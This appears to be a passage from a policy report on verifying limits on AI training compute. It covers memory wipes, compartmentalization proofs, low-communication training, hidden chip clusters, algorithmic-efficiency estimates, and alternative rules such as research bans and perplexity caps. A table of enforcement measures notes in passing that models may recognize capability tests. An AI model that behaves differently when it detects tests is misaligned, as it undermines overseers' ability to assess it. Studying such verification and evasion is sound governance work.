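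A daily 43-minute wipe uses 3 percent of the machine's time. If a wipe takes 24 hours, it can be done only about once a month for the same 3 percent. Keeping disks outside the inference racks would avoid most of the delay, though Amodo Design has not yet worked out what such a data center would look like.

Wipes make the limits on communication more effective. At 10 MB/s, a rack can send at most 864 gigabytes in a day, so a daily wipe would erase the one-terabyte update from the earlier example before the rack could finish sending it.

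The wipe has to cover all the memory at the same time, or the prover could move a checkpoint from one disk to another. A little memory always remains unwiped, because the machine needs some software to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design expects to keep this unwiped memory below one gigabyte. It has not yet found a way to wipe other devices that store data, such as network switches.

### Limits on what goes into each answer

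Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, turn the difference between training and inference into a property that a verifier can test. A workload is compartmentalized if its traffic divides into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet three conditions:

- A program that the prover fixed in advance, including the model's weights, produces the output from the input alone.
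- The input and the output are both below agreed sizes.
- Producing the output takes no more than an agreed amount of computation.

A network tap can record the traffic, and the prover can then repeat randomly chosen pairs. The verifier needs to check only the sizes, the amount of computation and whether the hashes match, so it doesn't have to see the weights or the users' conversations.

For example, suppose the fixed program runs a model with a trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens, or about 2 megabytes of text. Training a model of the same size on a trillion tokens would exceed every limit by a factor of a million or more:

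| | Permitted for one answer | Needed for training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 MB | 2 TB | 1 million |
| Computation | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 million |
| Weights and optimizer state | 2 MB | 16 TB | 8 million |

The last row shows why the prover could not divide the training into small pieces. The program is fixed, so it can't retain changes from an earlier piece, and each piece would have to receive the current weights and optimizer state as part of its input. These take up about 16 bytes per parameter in conventional training, which makes them eight million times too large.

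The margin is much smaller for small models. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, only 60 times the computation permitted for one answer. Its weights and optimizer state take up 16 gigabytes, or 8,000 times the input limit. Fine-tuning methods that change only a small part of a model also need to keep less data between training steps. Reuter and colleagues claim only that a data center could not pass their tests while carrying out a frontier training run, though they argue this holds even for algorithms designed to evade the tests.

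The prover will sometimes need to replace the fixed program, for instance to release a new model. If it could do this every few minutes, each replacement could bring in the results of more training, so an agreement would also have to limit how often the program changes. The method also requires exactly repeatable inference.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and move nearly all existing ones to data centers that both could audit. These sites would combine limits on communication between racks with memory wipes, network taps and re-execution. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, estimates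 that the technology could be ready in one to two years.

Some chips would still go undetected. The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining clear evidence. The estimate appears in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*.

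This estimate suggests how strict the other measures need to be. If 1 percent of the world's compute is hidden, slowing training on the monitored chips by a factor of 100 makes all of them together about as useful for secret training as the hidden chips, so the total available is about 2 percent of normal capacity. Slowing the monitored chips by a factor of 10,000 would only reduce this to just over 1 percent. If only 0.1 percent is hidden, slowing the monitored chips by a factor of up to about 1,000 is worthwhile.

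Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that governments could go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, as the plan's scenario assumes. The scenario also requires monitoring about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

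### Training that needs little communication

Limits on the links between racks work by slowing the constant communication that training usually needs, but researchers have developed methods that need much less. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their updates. In the earlier example, combining updates every 500 steps would mean 5,000 seconds of computing followed by 100,000 seconds of sending. The 10 MB/s limit would slow training by a factor of 21 instead of 10,000, and compressing the updates would reduce the delay further.

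Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the DiLoCo training method on their prototype with an 8-billion-parameter model. The method reduced traffic between the servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training, because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. But they tested a basic version of DiLoCo, and they don't know whether a dangerous run could work with far less traffic.

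Memory wipes and restrictions on memory size help here because they don't depend only on the amount of traffic. A group that trains alone for a long time must store its changes, and DiLoCo normally requires each group to hold a full copy of the model. Low-communication methods also make it easier to train outside large data centers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines this problem.

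A model small enough to train inside one rack would not need the restricted links. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* suggests that analyzing recorded traffic could help rule out unreported training even within a single rack.

### Training that is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because much of it is ordinary inference. A prover might do most of the work on chips licensed for inference and need unmonitored chips only for the updates. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that simple limits on communication might therefore hardly slow training. It proposes three stricter measures and estimates that any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

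- **Accounting for more than 95 percent of computation or memory.** The prover could then use less than 5 percent of the monitored chips for secret work, which would add little if it already had a hidden data center of about that size.
- **Wiping memory every few minutes.** The model changes throughout reinforcement learning, so the prover would have to keep sending new versions to the racks. A wipe would erase each version before it had fully arrived.
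- **Reducing undetected output to below 0.01 percent.** With re-execution this precise, the prover could pass off only a tiny share of the secret model's answers as ordinary errors, too few to train on.

None of these is ready. The sample account above explains 95.5 percent of the cluster's capacity if utilization is 40 percent, but less than 89 percent if utilization is 43 percent. Amodo Design's wipe takes 43 minutes even without disks, so it can't be done every few minutes. The re-execution prototypes considered in the proposal left about 1 percent of output unverified, which is 100 times too much. Cankaya's exact reproduction of inference, described earlier, may be the most promising way to close that gap. According to a note later added to the proposal, however, re-execution and accounting for memory are probably workable.

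According to the proposal, developers would probably need at least a year to find ways around such measures, unless AI greatly accelerates their research. The proposal also states that there is no apparent fundamental reason why training must always need more communication than inference.

### Chips outside the account

These methods apply only to chips the verifier knows about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared hardware from the scope of their network taps. A hidden data center would have no taps, meters or limits on its traffic.

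Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips if the owner did not try to hide them. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is usually visible from space. A site with 100 chips, however, fits in a shipping container. If a state concealed its sites, inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

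At 40 percent of peak speed, a hidden site of that size could reach the proposed limits quickly:

| Hidden chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A strict limit therefore depends on finding even fairly small sites. Even if every declared cluster were perfectly accounted for, a hidden site could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within the week.

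Sales records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because only a few factories can make them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for those already missing when the agreement began.

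## How more efficient algorithms weaken a compute limit

Even a verifier that could account for every chip would know only that the prover had stayed under the agreed compute limit. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so a level that required exceeding the limit when the agreement began may later be reachable within it.

### The limits in force and proposed

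The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models on other grounds. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to restrict a model's market access and fine its developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

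American rules have used a threshold ten times as high. The strictest proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1. The agreement would also require any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to be in a monitored facility.

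| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, notification, safety duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on the run and its security | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million | In force |
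| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24, or 10^23 for fine-tuning | Ban | Proposal |

European governments have mostly worried that their threshold is too low. France and Germany pushed to raise it to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

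As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. Meanwhile, better methods allow equally capable models to be trained with less compute, so some stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the unremarkable models, but also more of the capable ones.

### What a halving time means for a limit

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Researchers often express these gains as effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the improvement in efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP and should produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP at the reference date.

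If efficiency improves at a steady rate, the compute needed for a fixed capability is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/d)

Here C₀ is the compute needed at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the halving time, the time it takes the requirement to fall by half. With a halving time of 8 months, there are 36/8 = 4.5 halvings in three years, so the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the start would then take about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

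| Halving time | Fall in three years | Compute then needed for a 10^25 model | Time until it fits under 10^24 | Time until it fits under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 512 times | 2.0 × 10^22 | 13 months | 3.3 years |
| 8 months | 23 times | 4.4 × 10^23 | 27 months | 6.6 years |
| 12 months | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | 40 months | 10 years |

The halving time also determines how small a cluster can be and still matter. MIRI's draft would not require anyone to monitor a cluster of sixteen chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, this cluster would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. After three years of algorithmic progress, it could train an equally capable model in about six years if the halving time is 12 months, or in five weeks if it is 4 months.

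### How researchers estimate it

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of past gains in algorithmic efficiency, based on a statistical model fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that efficiency rose about 22,000 times in total, with the compute needed for a given level of performance halving every 8 months. The method assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the paper's authors now calls that assumption clearly false and accepts that the true rate could be much lower.

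Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this equation, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The estimates are 0.168 for k and 0.297 for the yearly rise in b, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

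The estimate of k rests on only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. Using the second generation alone gives an improvement by a factor of 4 a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20. The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses a more direct method that needs no such equation. It takes a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and traces how the least compute used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median result was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

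These results are noisy. For one score, the fitted line implied that the compute needed to reach it fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. The line began with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Training had not become ten times as efficient in that week; Grok 3 had used an unusually large amount of compute. Scher reran the analysis without the outliers and still found fast progress. He personally estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of 20 a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

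Researchers can also train old and new designs side by side. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, using models of up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

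Extending that trend to the larger training runs of 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Together, all the improvements they considered have cut it by a factor of 3,360 since 2012, or 2.1 per year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, two changes whose benefit depends on the size of the run. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so the totals are much less certain than the measurements.

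Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained published model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, better data and designs improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year, partly because runs this small miss gains that appear at larger scales. Patel and Han also caution that careful data filtering may help large models less than small ones.

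| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Halving time | Fall in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 18 months | 4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, mostly extrapolated | 2.1 times | 11 months | 9 times |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months | 23 times |
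| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 times | 4.6 months | About 220 times |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training | 10 times | 3.6 months | 1,000 times |
| Scher, calculated range | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 2–3 months | 4,000 to 200,000 times |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the spread is noise, but the studies also measure different things. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match an existing model, from frontier progress, which is how much better the best models would become if nobody had more compute. Catch-up is probably faster, because a follower knows the goal is reachable and can use the leader's model to produce training data.

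An agreement meant to stop known dangerous abilities from spreading should therefore plan for the catch-up rate. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every three months, developers could match a 10^25 model within a 10^24 limit after ten months. An agreement meant to prevent abilities that no model yet has depends more on the frontier rate. Such an agreement would also remove some of the help that followers get today, because nobody could lawfully train new, larger models for them to learn from, though existing models would still be available.

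Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, such as those in a treaty, might substantially slow algorithmic progress, since some ideas show their value only in large runs and researchers might never discover them in small ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is less hopeful, based on a catalog of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have produced half of them with eight H100s, or with no more compute than GPT-2's training used.

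The two findings are compatible because Barnett counts innovations, and half of the innovations may provide far less than half of the gain if a few large ones dominate. But Gundlach and colleagues' "large" runs used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban. Anyone training under even the strictest limit in the table could still get all the gains they describe. A cap would hold back only improvements that need runs larger than it allows, and nobody knows how many of those remain.

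Agreement between studies can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months. Two are about training and the third is about the cost of running a model, so the three don't confirm one another.

All these rates come from a period in which people did most of the research. Epoch AI describes what might happen if AI took over that work. Each generation of AI researchers could produce the next one faster if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, but the process would die down if efficiency less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, and they don't account for the possibility that many gains require larger training runs.

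The Epoch AI article predicts that compute will remain a serious bottleneck, but gives a probability of about 15 percent to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year once AI has automated the research. The compute needed would then halve about every three weeks. A model that had taken 10^25 FLOP to train would need only 10^20 by the end of the year, which is below every threshold discussed above. Work on data may be especially easy to automate, since a program can train small models on different datasets and compare the results.

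### Capability that the count misses

The halving formula is still based on the assumption that training compute is the right thing to count. But developers can make a model more capable in several ways that are reflected poorly or not at all in a count of the compute used in its own training run.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a loophole in which a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student below the threshold. The EU's guidelines try to close this loophole by counting the original model's compute too, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general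 purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The rule works only if the regulator knows there was a teacher, and Scher notes that public information often doesn't show whether a model was distilled.

Synthetic data raises the same problem less visibly. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 10 billion parameters on the text takes another 6 × 10^23. If the verifier counts only training, the student's run is legal under a 10^24 limit. If it also counts generating the text, the total is 2.6 times the limit. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher.

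Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability to an existing model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from this later training alone. A freeze on new pre-training would not have prevented those gains. The compute counts toward a total if the developer reports it, but many public estimates leave it out. A FLOP used this way may also add more capability than one used for pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

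Simpler fine-tuning is even harder to track because it typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. For a 10^25 FLOP run, 1 percent is 10^23 FLOP, the same as the separate limit in MIRI's draft.

Finally, users can use more compute when they run the model, which doesn't add to the training count. If a model solves a hard programming problem in 10 percent of attempts and a test can recognize a correct solution, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed 88 percent of the time. Extra attempts are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3.

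How much inference costs matter depends on the task. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each, so cost would hardly deter an attacker. A commenter on Scher's analysis replied that inference costs are large enough to matter for the most valuable work current models can do. A state doing such work on a huge scale would still need many chips, which a verifier might find even if the training run was small.

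### Training spread over small sites

More efficient algorithms reduce the compute a training run needs, and developers can also split the run across sites. Rahman simulated training across many sites linked by ordinary internet connections, with each site too small to fall under any registration rule proposed so far. In the simulation, a developer could pass 10^26 FLOP, the highest threshold in current law, with less than $4 billion of hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes such costs as unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build frontier AI.

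Rahman estimates that, because training across many sites is inefficient, the 10^26 FLOP would yield a model about as good as one from a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data center. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller published experiments, and a real project would have to hide thousands of sites and the people who maintained them. But most of these obstacles shrink as algorithms improve, because developers can then train an equally good model with a smaller run, which needs fewer sites.

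### Why the largest clusters still matter

Developers' spending suggests that more efficient algorithms have not removed the need for large amounts of compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Some of this money goes to serving customers and running experiments, but companies that could train a frontier model on a small cluster would have little reason to spend so much.

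Better algorithms also help developers who already have the most chips. If efficiency rises tenfold, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP gets the equivalent of 10^25, while one with 10^26 gets the equivalent of 10^27. The gap between them is still a factor of 100. If gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the gap widens.

A cap would therefore slow progress even if it could not stop it. Suppose efficiency doubles every 8 months and the compute in leading training runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year. Over three years, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1,450 without a cap, but only 23 if a cap held compute constant.

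The difference in capability would be smaller, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models have been gaining 0.55 points a year on their capability scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held constant, better algorithms and data alone would add about 0.3 points a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 points a year, a 0.55-point gain would take nearly two years instead of one.

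A limit well below today's largest training runs would delay developers for longer. Rahman's paper cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which is 66 times the limit MIRI proposes. To match GPT-5 within that limit, developers would need the required compute to halve about six times. That would take two years if it halves every 4 months, four years if every 8 months, and six years if every 12. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at their limit could become much more capable over time, so their draft also restricts research.

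Whether such a delay is enough depends on the danger. The European Commission's *General FAQ* ties systemic risk to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under that kind of rule, it matters little that last year's abilities now take little compute, because the leading models will have improved. But if the concern is that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. It remains even when others have better models, and each halving of the compute needed puts that level within reach of more people.

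## Adjusting or supplementing a compute limit

An agreement can respond to more efficient algorithms by lowering its compute limit over time or by adding rules about something other than compute. This is already a practical question. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that were the most capable available, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 points out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that this is below the threshold in California's and New York's laws. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN says the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

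### Lowering the limit on a schedule

If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every eight months, a limit that halves at the same rate keeps the ability out of reach, and the verifier still only has to count FLOP. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets its parties change the thresholds after it takes effect, and only a small number of countries, starting with the United States and China, must approve a change. Anthropic has made a more modest proposal for domestic rules. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers to 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

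A schedule for lowering the limit has to assume how quickly the compute needed to train an equivalent model falls, and published estimates of the halving time range from about 2 to 18 months. If the limit halves every 12 months but the compute needed halves every 4, then after two years the limit will have fallen by a factor of 4 and the compute needed by a factor of 64. A model that once required exactly the limit would then require only a sixteenth of the compute allowed. Lowering the limit too quickly would outlaw a lot of harmless work.

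Even if the limit falls at a perfectly chosen rate, finding the chips that could break it eventually becomes a problem. At 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The table starts with a limit of 10^26 FLOP and shows how long it takes for the limit to fall far enough that a cluster of each size could break it by running for 100 days.

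| Cluster | Limit it could reach (FLOP) | 4-month halving | 8-month halving | 12-month halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 3.5 × 10^25 | 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 chips | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.9 years |
| 100 chips | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.7 years | 5.5 years | 8.2 years |
| 16 chips | 5.5 × 10^22 | 3.6 years | 7.2 years | 10.8 years |

Satellite detection becomes unreliable at roughly the scale in the first row. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. Electricity records don't help much with small sites either. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, but a site with 100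 chips draws only about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of those.

In this table, a cluster would need about 2,900 chips to reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and about 290 to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24. A violator who trained for a year instead would need fewer than a third as many chips, and faster chips would reduce the number further.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep control of monitored sites even if the limit is lowered, because inspectors could have a site switched off if they could not tell what it was doing. Tracking new chips should also keep working for some years. They expect enforcement to fail first at hidden clusters. After that, each further cut tightens the rules for countries that declared their chips but does little about countries that hid some.

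### Using compute as a filter

A compute limit that acts as a ban has to be set accurately, because a mistake either permits something dangerous or forbids something useful. If exceeding the limit only leads to an examination, setting it too low does much less harm. Heim and Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute was the best available measure for deciding which models to examine, because it rises with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. They did not think compute alone should determine what safeguards a model needs.

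The argument depended on how developers were making progress at the time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the years when new capabilities came mainly from larger pre-training runs. Regulators could see who was attempting such a run by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict the model's capabilities from its size, so they had time to prepare.

A compute filter fails when a capable model falls below its threshold, because nobody then examines the model. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this may already have happened at 10^26 FLOP. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research.

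The simplest remedy is to set the filter much lower than the threshold for a ban. A filter at 10^24 FLOP would catch many unremarkable models, but a short set of tests could clear most of them. Regulators could also look at a developer's total compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company that kept every run small could therefore still stand out by its total compute for the year. A verifier would need the same compute accounting to check that total as to check compliance with a ban, although an error of a few percent would matter less.

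### Rules about how a model is trained

An agreement could also specify which methods, data and parent models a developer may use. A new algorithm would then be a violation in itself, however little compute the run took. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes several rules of this kind:

- **Methods.** Anyone training on a monitored cluster submits the code, and reviewers confirm that every algorithm in it is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.
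- **Data.** The agreement limits how much AI-generated text a run may include, which models may write it, or what subjects it may cover.
- **Skills.** To keep models from automating AI research, no more than 5 percent of the training tokens may be computer code, and the finished model must score below a set level on tests of research ability.

To enforce any of these, the verifier needs to know what actually went into the run, which a checked training transcript shows. For parent models, the verifier also needs the transcript of every model that supplied weights or wrote training text. Scher considers the existing methods for proving what data a model was trained on too immature to use. Reviewers would also have to recognize forbidden material. Telling code from ordinary prose is fairly easy, but judging whether a new way of selecting web pages counts as a prohibited improvement is much harder.

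A transcript would also let the parties correct a compute limit for efficiency, without having to guess a halving time. The verifier could train two small models, one with the declared recipe and one with an agreed reference recipe, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result:

counted compute = actual compute × (compute the reference recipe needs / compute the declared recipe needs)

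If the reference recipe needs 10^20 FLOP and the declared one needs 2.5 × 10^19, the declared recipe is four times as efficient. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^24, twice MIRI's limit.

The correction is accurate only if the small test predicts the efficiency gain at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements help large models much more than small ones, so a ratio measured on small models could be too low for a large run. The ratio would also depend on what the test measured, since a training recipe might be four times as efficient at predicting web text and twenty times as efficient at programming. A developer would also have to submit its best methods for inspection. These can be short enough for a reviewer to remember, which makes them harder to protect than a file of weights. Scher suggests automated review that reports only violations.

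Rules on content can be enforced only on monitored clusters. A group could develop a new method on a few hidden chips and train with it there, leaving no transcript to check. Scher still ranks the review of training code among the most valuable measures, because a group with only a small hidden cluster would want to use a large monitored one for the final run, and the review would prevent that.

### Restricting the research

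Algorithms become more efficient because people work on them. If that work stopped, a fixed compute limit would remain effective for much longer. MIRI's draft agreement therefore pairs its limits on training with a ban on some research. Scher's paper examines how countries could check that others were obeying the ban.

Scher informally guesses that making such research illegal would reduce worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a crude assumption, an 8-month halving time would lengthen to between 6.7 and 67 years. Enforcement looks possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need many chips. But many of the innovations in Barnett's catalog needed only a handful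 of chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

The paper lists 28 measures. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at organizations that have declared themselves, five at monitored chips, and three at keeping knowledge and models from spreading.

| Measure | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | A US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 | Somebody has to know, and be willing to talk |
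| Short-notice inspections | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any site, with no right to refuse | No country has ever used that right |
| Inspectors based permanently at a laboratory | Every US nuclear power plant has had them since 1978 | They see only the work done there |
| AI systems that review a laboratory's code | Automated tools that search code for bugs | The laboratory may deceive the reviewer or keep code from it |
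| Screening what users ask AI models to do | Developers' own filters against misuse | Users can disguise requests or use unmonitored chips |
| Testing models for unexplained gains in ability | None given | Models may recognize the tests |

Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work can be used now, and Scher expects them to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. A project that breaks a research ban has to recruit specialists, any of whom could report it. Most methods for checking how chips are used still need considerable development.

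Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project would need chips but hardly any people, which would remove most of the potential informants. These systems are also easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge for this reason, and suggests that an agreement should also prevent the development and spread of models that can do AI research.

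Someone also has to define which research is forbidden, a question Scher deliberately leaves open. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address this with a rule that restricts the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They would rather count a harmless activity than miss one that improves capabilities, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes the rule easier to apply, but it does little to prevent small experiments like those behind many past innovations.

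A research ban would also intrude on far more people than a limit on training would. Scher acknowledges that a government could use the interviews, searches and monitoring software on researchers' computers to suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

The remaining option is to measure the model itself. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, so that humanity stays in charge of its own future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure, as Pachocki (2026) had eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

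Perplexity summarizes how much probability a model gives to the words that actually come next. For a text of n tokens, where the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 (lower is better) and its perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

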